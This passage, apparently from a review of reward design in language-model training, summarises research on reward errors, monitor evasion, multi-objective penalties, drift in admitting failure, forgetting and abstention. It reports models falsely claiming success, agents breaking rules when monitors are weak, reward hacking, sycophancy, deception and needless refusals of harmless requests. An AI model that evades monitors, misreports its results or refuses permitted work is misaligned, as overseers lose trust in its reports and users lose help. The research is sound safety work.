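Paying for better ratings could make these errors rarer. Raising detection from 14% to 50% cuts the factor on an error's odds from 0.57 to 0.11. Experts don't need to check every comparison. If experts who catch an error 90% of the time handle one comparison in five, and ordinary raters who catch it 14% of the time handle the rest, the factor falls to about 0.30. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful, or several raters per answer. Using several raters helps less when they all miss the same error, as they might with a confident falsehood.

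Checkable rewards help more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the trained models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is the most useful control in the experiment because it suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. A program can also perfectly check the RewardBench 2 instructions that the best reward models handled worst, such as avoiding a particular letter, so there is no good reason to use a learned score for them.

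However, a program that scores answers can catch only the errors it tests for. The programming reward that led to misleading programs was also a program, but it used two simple tests instead of the benchmark's average of 34. Nobody can write a complete test for much of what people ask language models to do, such as giving medical advice without omitting a relevant risk.

AI critics could help with these cases by pointing out errors for raters to confirm. The RewardBench 2 results give some reason for hope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than the best dedicated reward models at recognising mathematical errors, but worse at recognising factual ones. Replacing one judge with another may therefore only change which errors go unseen, so it would make more sense to combine them. Wen and colleagues point out that few of these methods have been tested on errors that training had made misleading. One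 detector was almost perfect at catching flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the programs in their study.

Checking may also improve more slowly than the model's ability to evade it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. If breaking the rule gains one point and getting caught loses five, breaking it increases the expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. A better monitor reduces that expected gain, but further training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. Baum concludes that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive to break rules.

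This gives developers a reason to exclude some of what they can see from the reward. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa use the accidental run to explain why. A monitor that reads the reasoning can still alert people to a shortcut, and they can then fix the task or test that allowed it. The drawback is that training doesn't directly discourage objectionable content in the reasoning.

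## What happens to other errors when one penalty is added, removed or reweighted?

Leaving an error out of the reward can also change how often a model makes other errors. When the reward is a sum of several penalties, the tilting formula multiplies an answer's odds by exp(−Δ/β) for each penalised error it contains. If two errors occur independently in the reference model, penalising one does not change how often the other occurs.

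Errors are often linked, for example through answer length. Suppose half of a reference model's answers are short and half are long. Short answers omit something important 60% of the time and include irrelevant material 10% of the time. For long answers, the figures are 20% and 50%. Within each length, the two errors are independent.

| Penalty | Omissions | Irrelevant material | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
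| None | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 3β on omissions | 3.2% | 36% | 65% |
| 3β on each error | 4.0% | 2.7% | 52% |

Penalising omissions favours long answers, so irrelevant material becomes more common even though nothing rewards it. Adding a penalty on irrelevant material nearly eliminates it and barely affects omissions, because 38% of the reference model's answers had neither error. If almost every answer had one error or the other, there would be a much stronger trade-off between reducing omissions and reducing irrelevant material.

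### Three errors with separate rewards

The clearest controlled test is an early one on a small model, T5-large. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had it answer questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. After SFT on 1,000 examples, crowdworkers marked three kinds of error in its answers:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
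- facts that were false or that the passages didn't support
- missing information

Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance model scored each clause +1 or −1, the factuality model scored each sentence the same way, and the completeness model gave the whole answer one score. The researchers then used PPO to maximise a weighted sum of the three, with a KL penalty. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model for overall quality on the same crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers.

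Human raters checked the results on 200 test questions. Training on overall preference greatly reduced factual errors but increased irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The model trained with separate rewards made even fewer factual errors, and irrelevant text did not increase. Raters found its answers more complete than those of the preference-trained model in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. They also preferred its answers overall slightly more often (30.5% against 24.5%), although the other model had been trained directly on such preferences.

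Unlike the single reward, the separate rewards also show where in the answer an error occurs. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in another experiment, where toxicity was the only penalised error. They trained GPT-2 with either one toxicity score for the whole text or a score after each sentence. The worst toxicity score in four attempts fell, on average, from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence scores. The single score also made the text noticeably less fluent, while the sentence scores hardly affected fluency. Some side effects of a penalty may therefore occur because the penalty doesn't identify which part of the output was bad.

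### Removing one reward

Wu and colleagues repeated the training with one reward missing to see how each reward affected the other errors. In the table, relevance is the share of clauses that the reward models classified as free of error, and factuality is the same measure for sentences. Completeness is an average score with no fixed scale.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
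|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the factuality reward, the factuality score fell below the starting model's. The model tended to answer without using the passages, and it made many things up. This is good evidence against the strong form of the asymmetry, because the error changed a lot when nothing penalised it.

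But much of this fall comes from shorter answers. Assuming sentences stayed about the same length, the number of false sentences per answer rose by only about 10% over the starting model, while the share of sentences that were false rose from 26.5% to 36%. The model seems mostly to have dropped accurate sentences taken from the passages. More than 80% of the factual errors that crowdworkers marked were in direct answers to the question, which the model kept.

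Removing the relevance reward instead led the model to copy large parts of the passages, which made its answers 76% longer and gave them very high completeness scores. The factuality score fell slightly, from 0.825 with all three rewards to 0.771. Because the answers were also longer, each contained an estimated 2.3 times as many false sentences.

Removing the completeness reward did the least damage. Completeness stayed slightly above its starting level, perhaps because the factuality reward encouraged the model to use the passages. An unpenalised error can therefore become much more common or slightly less common, depending on what the remaining rewards favour.

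### Changing the weights

Wu and colleagues also kept all three rewards but changed the weight on relevance, leaving the other two weights fixed.

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

A heavier weight on relevance reduced irrelevant text but made answers less complete and raised the share of false sentences. As before, the factuality score partly reflects length. When the weight rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the estimated number of false sentences per answer hardly changed, because the answers became 24% shorter. The higher share of false sentences might therefore matter less to someone who reads the whole answer than to someone who relies on a single sentence from it.

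The mix of errors also changed during training. The relevance reward rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. Stopping training at a different point would have produced a different mix of errors from the same rewards.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a similar problem in newer reasoning models, where training a model to make a larger share of its statements true tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers. A reward for detail can fix that, but it can also lead to long, accurate answers that have little to do with the question. So developers may need a third reward, for relevance, as in the T5-large experiment.

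### How reliable are these scores?

The scores in the last two tables come from the same reward models that Wu and colleagues used in training, so a language model could raise its score by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. This is less of a concern when a score falls after the corresponding reward is removed, because training no longer pushes the language model to exploit that reward model.

Human raters confirmed the results of the comparison between the starting model, the preference-trained model and the model with all three rewards, but they did not rate the versions with a missing reward or different weights. Wu and colleagues themselves read 30 examples from the reweighted models and found that 24 fitted the pattern. The length measurements don't depend on a reward model.

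The reward for overall preference was also inaccurate, matching people's choices on only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The completeness model was correct on 70.9% of its pairs, but Wu and colleagues built those pairs from crowdworkers' corrections, which may have made them easier.

The relevance model labelled single clauses with 69.6% accuracy and the factuality model labelled single sentences with 77.8% accuracy, but neither task involved choosing between answers. If the test data had the same mix of labels as the training data, always predicting "no error" would be about 52% accurate for relevance and 68% for factuality, so the factuality model improved less on that baseline. Still, specific questions seem easier to judge consistently. Two crowdworkers agreed on 83% of clauses for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality and 85% of answers for completeness.

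### Checklists and error lists

Developers can now penalise separate errors without training a reward model for each one. With a rubric reward, a general model, called the judge, checks an output against a list of criteria and adds up the weights of the criteria the output meets. The judge can also list or count errors.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on virtual try-on, where an image model shows a person wearing a chosen garment. The results may not carry over to text, but the paper measured several kinds of error under each reward. The table shows results for garments photographed flat. Lower is better for the error count, and higher is better for the other columns.

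| Reward | Weighted error count | Garment placement and shape | Realism | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.02 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.760 |
| Explicit list of errors | 6.03 | 0.846 | 0.735 | 0.709 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 0.864 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Implicit error count | 5.31 | 0.873 | 0.803 | 0.794 |

With the explicit list, the error count hardly changed, but garments improved and lighting got worse, even though the list penalised lighting errors. Ikezogwo and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent judging. At one point in training, the judge found no errors in 24.5% of images and as many as 26 in others. It gave one image a perfect score despite its missing sleeves, and marked down a better one for small flaws.

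The implicit version asked the judge to count errors internally and report only a score for each quality. With this version, all the scores in the table improved. More detailed penalties therefore help only if the judge applies them consistently. Automated judges produced all of these results, and people checked the error-count metric on only 25 examples.

The rubric reward did worse than a single overall score. In one case, 19 of its 37 criteria were generic checks that every candidate image passed. Ikezogwo and colleagues say these checks diluted the signal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because points that every candidate receives cancel out in GRPO's advantages. A more convincing explanation is that the judge could only pass or fail each criterion, so a slightly misplaced neckline could lose as many points as missing sleeves.

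Each reward also left a different flaw. The rubric led to blurred fabric, the overall score to strong colours and contrast, and the implicit count to altered backgrounds. Under the implicit count, preservation of the person and background improved least. It was already close to its maximum and varied least between candidate images, so the model had little to learn from.

### When rewards cancel out

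Adding rewards together can hide a serious error in an answer that is otherwise good. Suppose an answer has an advantage of +1.2 for helpfulness and −1.0 for safety. With equal weights the total is +0.2, so training slightly encourages the unsafe answer. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the rewards agree by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its parts. A value of 1 means they agree completely, and this answer gets 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. The method leaves answers with low values out of training. It did better than ordinary GRPO at tool use and at combining helpfulness with safety.

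*From Competition to Synergy* (2025) reports that about half the images in a typical training group had conflicting rewards when a model was trained to generate pictures of a particular subject from a written description. Simply adding the rewards gave a small positive advantage to one picture that didn't follow the description and to another that didn't preserve the subject's identity.

But two goals can conflict in individual outputs without being opposed overall. *ORPG* (2026) compared the average parameter changes that would improve usefulness and harmlessness. These changes pointed in broadly the same direction for most of training and conflicted only late in the run, if at all. Answers that are better on one measure may usually be better on the other, even if there are many exceptions.

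The amount of conflict also depends on the training method. *GPDPO* (2026) describes a method that learns from pairs of answers on which the rewards agree. The method reduced conflicts faster than GRPO and ended with fewer. Some of the competition between penalties may therefore come from how developers combine them, rather than from a limit on what the model can do.

### Ten failures, separately and together

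*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested targeted training on a much larger scale. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. The agents trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one GPU for about 30 minutes per method.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score, with hallucination at 40%. These results are somewhat inflated because each is usually the best of 150 or more attempts, but the top methods also improved scores on tests the agents had not seen. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures those researchers tackled, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

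These runs did not measure whether fixing one failure worsened another. Chen and colleagues point out that a new failure could have appeared without affecting the score. They did check general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear loss.

Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check missed this because it could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The tests shared the same prompts, so they weren't fully independent, but this still looks like a real side effect. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases.

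Chen and colleagues then had agents work on ten failures at once, using models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Some of the failures were different from those in the first runs, and another AI model tested for all ten in simulated conversations. All ten failures improved in 116 of the 340 trained versions of the smaller model and in 141 of the 227 versions of the larger one. Of the smaller model's versions, 135 became more willing to help with harmful requests, most only slightly. Only two versions of the smaller model, and none of the larger, got significantly worse on any of the ten failures.

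The ten penalties barely interfered with one another, but they did interfere with helpfulness. Of the 73 versions of the smaller model that failed a check, 69 refused harmless requests too readily. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the best passing version and the highest-scoring failing version each closed.

| Failure | Best version that passed | Rejected for needless refusals |
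|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

More refusals went with much better scores on most of the failures, which may be why the penalties for them mostly worked together. In the T5-large experiment, by contrast, completeness favoured longer answers and relevance favoured shorter ones. Whether penalties compete may therefore depend less on their number than on whether one change in behaviour satisfies them all. If one change does, it is likely to worsen something the penalties don't cover, so developers need to measure that too. In the case of refusals, they had to check for needless ones. Developers can also change the training questions, for instance by adding unanswerable ones, which a later section covers.

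A final experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data and could change nothing else. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues again rejected versions that got significantly worse on any of the ten or refused harmless requests more often. They did not test for most other failures, so this training may have missed or caused problems that Anthropic's full training would have reduced.

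## What happens to behaviour that the reward leaves out?

If the strong form of the asymmetry were true, behaviour that the reward ignores would not change. A single training run is a poor test, because any change might be due to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the same training 20 times and measured how often the resulting models admitted that an attempt had failed.

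### Twenty runs of the same training

In the Countdown task, a model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once, and a program checks the result. Feng and colleagues first used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to solve these problems and to admit when it found no solution. Of the 1,000 training examples, 135 contained such an admission.

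They then trained the model for 300 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty, rewarding only correct answers. A failed answer received the same reward whether or not the model admitted the failure, so not admitting it was an error that training did not penalise. The runs differed only in random choices, such as the order of the problems.

| | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
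| Problems solved | 34.0% | 49.0% | 4.7 points |
| Failures admitted | 25.7% | 90.3% | 18.5 points |

The rate of admissions varied 3.9 times as much across runs as the rate of success, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The average admission rate changed little, from 67.7% of failures before GRPO to 62.8% after it. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below, so the behaviour drifted rather than steadily declining. A developer who trained the model only once could have concluded that GRPO made it much more candid or much less candid.

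When a model didn't admit a failure, it either gave a wrong answer without comment or claimed success. In one case, the model reported a check that came to the target of 10, then gave an expression that equals 15. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

Some of the drift was only a change in wording. The main measure is based on phrases such as "unable to find", and using the broadest alternative measure reduces the standard deviation from 18.5 points to 11.3. The choice of test problems matters less. Feng and colleagues used 20 problems on which the starting model had failed and admitted it, but the range was about as wide on 80 others (12% to 88%).

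### How small differences grow

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and the data fixed and changed only how the hardware split up each batch. Across six such setups, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8% and the share of problems solved from 32.7% to 46.3%. When they repeated a setup exactly, they got identical results all five times.

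Runs can also diverge late in training. Ten continuations from one saved state at step 150, each with different random samples, ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. That was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the typical standard deviation was about 10 percentage points.

Behaviours other than admitting failure also drift. In a control experiment, half of the answers in the SFT examples opened with "Thanks for the question.", and nothing in the prompt determined which half. After GRPO, the share of answers with the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. In another version, each prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the examples used the phrase only after A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150. At step 300, 19 still did, and the other followed it 99.3% of the time.

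The reward ignored the phrase in both versions, so the difference must come from how firmly SFT had fixed its use. Part of the explanation may be that the same proportional fall in odds has little effect on a rate near 100%. In the Countdown run with the fewest admissions, the odds of an admission fell to about a sixth of their starting value. The same fall would take a behaviour that starts at 99.9% only to 99.4%. When a behaviour is nearly universal, training also has few examples of the alternative to reinforce.

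But a clear rule doesn't always prevent drift. Feng and colleagues also trained models to use a meaningless sentence only after failures. The rate for a sentence about a copper kettle stayed between 59% and 94%, but the rate for "Roses are red, violets are blue" ranged from 10% to 91%.

GRPO may also affect admissions indirectly. In a group with both right and wrong answers, all the admissions are in wrong answers, so they get a negative advantage. Protecting the admissions from this raised their rate by 19 points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but larger follow-ups found no reliable effect. Removing the negative advantage from all failed answers didn't reduce the variation between runs.

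### Other models and longer training

The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2-1B, another small model, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B when it had to find shortest paths through a grid. In the grid task, admissions ranged from 0% to 99% across 20 runs, while success on a separate set of problems ranged from 46% to 61%.

The evidence from larger models is less clear. Across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, admissions ranged from 0% to 77%, but problems solved also ranged from 15% to 56%. Runs that differ that much in ability may well differ in other ways too. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues skipped SFT and asked for admissions in the prompt. In eight runs, the phrase detector found admissions in 6% to 63% of failures, and estimates corrected by blind reading ranged from 17% to 100%. Success rates ranged from 30% to 62%. The drift therefore doesn't depend on teaching admissions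 by SFT, but eight runs are too few to establish how it changes with model size.

Some models and methods drifted much less. Eight PPO runs ended between 67% and 81%, but they also solved fewer problems. Three runs of a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed close together, and three runs of Gemma 2 didn't show the wide variation either.

With longer training, admissions may decline rather than drift. Three of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs continued to step 600, where the phrase detector found admissions in 4%, 0% and 0% of failures. The broadest detector still found them in 10% to 22%. Five of the 7-billion-parameter runs also continued to step 600, and their final rates ranged from 0% to 92%.

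### Keeping a behaviour in place

Developers could simply reward admissions. But in a related coding experiment, a reward couldn't bring them back once the model had stopped producing them, and nobody can list every behaviour worth keeping. Feng and colleagues instead restored a KL penalty, but only on failed answers in a valid format. For each token in such an answer, the penalty is

β × (e^d − d − 1), where d = log(π_ref / π)

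The KL penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability, and it grows as the two probabilities diverge. Correct answers can change. The table shows the effect when β is 0.04.

| Setting | Variation in admissions, relative to no penalty | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 47% | −6.0 points |
| Shortest path, 1.5B | 30% | −8.3 points |
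| Countdown, 7B | 32% | +6.9 points |

The penalty reduced variation in all three settings, but both small models became worse at the task. Penalising every answer in the small Countdown model lowered performance by another 2.4 points, with no clear further benefit. Some of the reduction in variation came from slower learning, since unpenalised runs also varied less when they had learned about as much as the penalised runs. Their standard deviation at that point was 13.9 points, compared with 18.9 at step 300 and 8.9 for runs with the penalty.

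The drawback may be hard to avoid. Penalizing only the text around the admission had no detectable effect on variation. Penalizing only the failed reasoning before the admission worked about as well as the full penalty, but the drawback was about as large. That reasoning is also what the model has to change to get better at the task.

At 7 billion parameters, the penalty also raised the average rate of admissions from 32% to 80%, or from 52% to 84% by a broader measure. Feng and colleagues say the penalty mainly preserved the starting model's behaviour, so ordinary training must have lowered the rate at that size as well as making it vary. The gain in problems solved comes from one model on one task, and they don't claim that larger models can be trained with the penalty without a loss in performance.

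### When training erases other abilities

Admissions of failure occur in the answers that training rewards. Researchers have separately studied what happens to abilities that the training task doesn't use. They call a large loss of such abilities catastrophic forgetting.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and tested them on several others, including mathematics and safety. They compared GRPO with SFT, which used correct answers written by a larger model. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, with gains shown as negative losses.

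| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

After SFT on Countdown, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after GRPO it was 42.0%. The zero probably means that the model had stopped replying normally rather than lost everything it knew.

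The KL penalty explains little of this difference. When Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use without a KL penalty, trying dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and SFT. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning still preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities than SFT did.

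### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Both teams attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates during training. SFT usually trains the model on answers from elsewhere, which it may have been very unlikely to give. Reinforcement learning can only make answers the model already gives more or less likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues illustrated this with a small network trained to tell even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 10% and "7" 30%. Removing the wrong answer and keeping the others in proportion gives "4" 86% of the time and "2" 14%, with a KL divergence of 0.36 from the starting policy. SFT on examples that label every even digit "2" ends up just as accurate, but with a divergence of 2.3.

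Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, when rewards are 0 or 1, an idealised form of policy-gradient training ends at the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one. They call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor". The proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. Its result also conflicts with the analysis by Sinha and colleagues described earlier, in which training without a KL penalty favours whichever correct answer is already more likely. Real training may stay fairly close to the starting policy without preserving the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

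Experiments support the role of on-policy data more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot about as little as with GRPO. Training on both good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in SFT by having the model write new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Having it write them only once, before training, did not prevent forgetting.

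It is less certain how well the KL divergence itself predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task and found that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as later training on school mathematics moved models further from their starting point, though larger models lost less.

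Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced more divergence but less forgetting than SFT on its own answers. A large divergence therefore suggests that a model may have forgotten something, but it doesn't measure how much.

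In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) separate two kinds of loss. A model may stop using an old behaviour, or it may keep using it while the behaviour itself changes. They treat the model as a mixture that gives a share w of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new behaviour. If the two never overlap, SFT on new examples alone has the loss

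−log(1 − w) + a term for errors in the new behaviour

Let w be the weight the model gives to the old behaviour. The first part of the SFT loss falls from 0.69 when w is 50% to 0.11 when w is 10% and zero when w is zero, so SFT removes the old behaviour even if the model still represents it perfectly. Mixing old examples into the data prevents this. If they make up 20% of the data, the loss is lowest when w is 20%.

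For reinforcement learning, the analysis uses a target that already includes the old behaviour, as a KL penalty would provide. Training then preserves the old behaviour's share. It can also distort the old behaviour, but only by an amount that depends on its overlap with the new behaviour. For two normal distributions whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, that overlap is exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.61 when δ is 2 and 0.01 when δ is 6.

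The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is not quite even, because only reinforcement learning's target includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the result depends on these targets as well as on the training objectives. The analysis also does not explain why GRPO without a KL penalty forgets so little. But overlap may explain why admissions drift while unrelated abilities survive. Admissions are part of the Countdown answers that training changes, whereas an answer about history has little in common with them.

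### Which unrewarded behaviours stay

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They used RLVR or SFT to train four instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or code, then checked for changes in 15 measures that the training didn't target, such as refusals, sycophancy and truthfulness. The average change was 1.5 points after RLVR and 5.0 after SFT. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 3 clearly shifted after RLVR and 18 after SFT.

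Adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced the drift. In tests on two of the models, the average change fell from 4.7 points to 2.3 at the strongest setting. But the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it also undid some improvements.

After RLVR, Llama 3.1 8B became better at refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it hallucinated much more on a test that included questions about things that don't exist. Rewarding only correct answers may have made it more willing to answer any question, though the experiment didn't test this.

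A reward can also change something it doesn't mention, as with the invented remarks in mathematics answers described earlier. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the size of this effect in training with a KL penalty. If s is 1 when an answer has some unrewarded property and 0 otherwise, the property's rate changes at the optimum by

Cov(s, W) / average of W, where W = exp(reward / β)

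Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a useful caveat appears in 30% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for right answers and β at 0.5, caveats fall from 40% of all answers to 32%, although the reward does not penalise them. But Cho and colleagues found that safety held steady or improved in Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code.

The formula covers only prompts that appear in training. Training also changes the model's behaviour on other prompts, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them, and these changes can be harmful. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used rewards for mathematics alone to train a model that handles both images and text. Its performance on a perception task fell by 7%, and it dropped behind the starting model after about 100 steps. A KL penalty may not prevent this, because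 developers normally calculate it on the training prompts. Adding perception and other general tasks to the training prevented the loss and made the model slightly better than the starting model.

The strong form of the asymmetry is therefore wrong in general, though it is roughly right for many abilities outside the training task when developers use reinforcement learning. A behaviour is most likely to stay the same if the model already shows it almost always or almost never and it has little to do with success on the task. Optional habits within the trained answers are likely to drift, especially without a KL penalty. Abilities are most likely to degrade under SFT on new examples alone, but long or narrow reinforcement learning can erode them too.

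## Must a model trade accuracy against the kinds of failure it makes?

The frequency of admissions of failure drifted in the Countdown experiments because the reward did not depend on them. A developer can reward a model for admitting ignorance, but then has to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid one wrong answer.

### When should a model answer?

A model can respond to a factual question with a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, and the rewards for these outcomes set the exchange rate between them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns an average of

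q − λ(1 − q)

This is better than the 0 for abstaining whenever q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the developer sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t / (1 − t)

Kalai and colleagues proved that if a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. If wrong answers instead lose points and abstaining still scores 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. That threshold is zero with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 and 90% with 9.

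For any three rewards, the threshold is (abstention − wrong) / (right − wrong). If abstaining earns 0.1, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, the threshold is 10%.

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, 60% on another 30 and 10% on the last 20.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
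| 0% | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |
| 50% | 63 | 17 | 20 | 79% |
| 75% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 50% avoids 18 wrong answers and loses only two right ones. Raising it again to 75% avoids 12 more wrong answers but loses 18 right ones, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

How many correct answers a model must give up to avoid errors depends on how well it can predict which questions it will get right. Suppose it would answer 65 of 100 questions correctly. If it could identify those 65, it could abstain on the rest and avoid all 35 errors without losing a correct answer. If it couldn't predict this at all, it could only abstain at random, and about 65% of its remaining answers would be right however often it abstained.

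### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and each response counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two OpenAI models.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, their scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75λ and 22 − 26λ, respectively. The scores are equal when 49λ = 2, or when λ is about 0.04. Because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages, the true break-even value could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. So if a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better model.

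It still guesses a lot. Only 46% of the answers it gives are right, so if each wrong answer lost 1 point, it would score −4, below the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question. o4-mini would score −51.

The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so comparing them doesn't show how changing the reward would affect either one. Training a model to reason doesn't always make it guess more. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because reasoning helped them recognise what they didn't know.

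### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested more directly what happens when the reward never favours abstaining. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number, making a condition vague or removing the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that about 87% of the changes had worked.

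They then used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward followed two rules:

- On a solvable problem, a right answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.
- On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 1 and anything else earned 0.

Ordinary training contains only solvable problems, so it never rewards "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in a test called UMWP before this training and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell in the other models. Shi and colleagues call this decline the hallucination tax.

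They repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones. The table compares the two kinds of training. AMC23 is a set of solvable problems from a school mathematics contest.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP: ordinary → 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on AMC23: ordinary → 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
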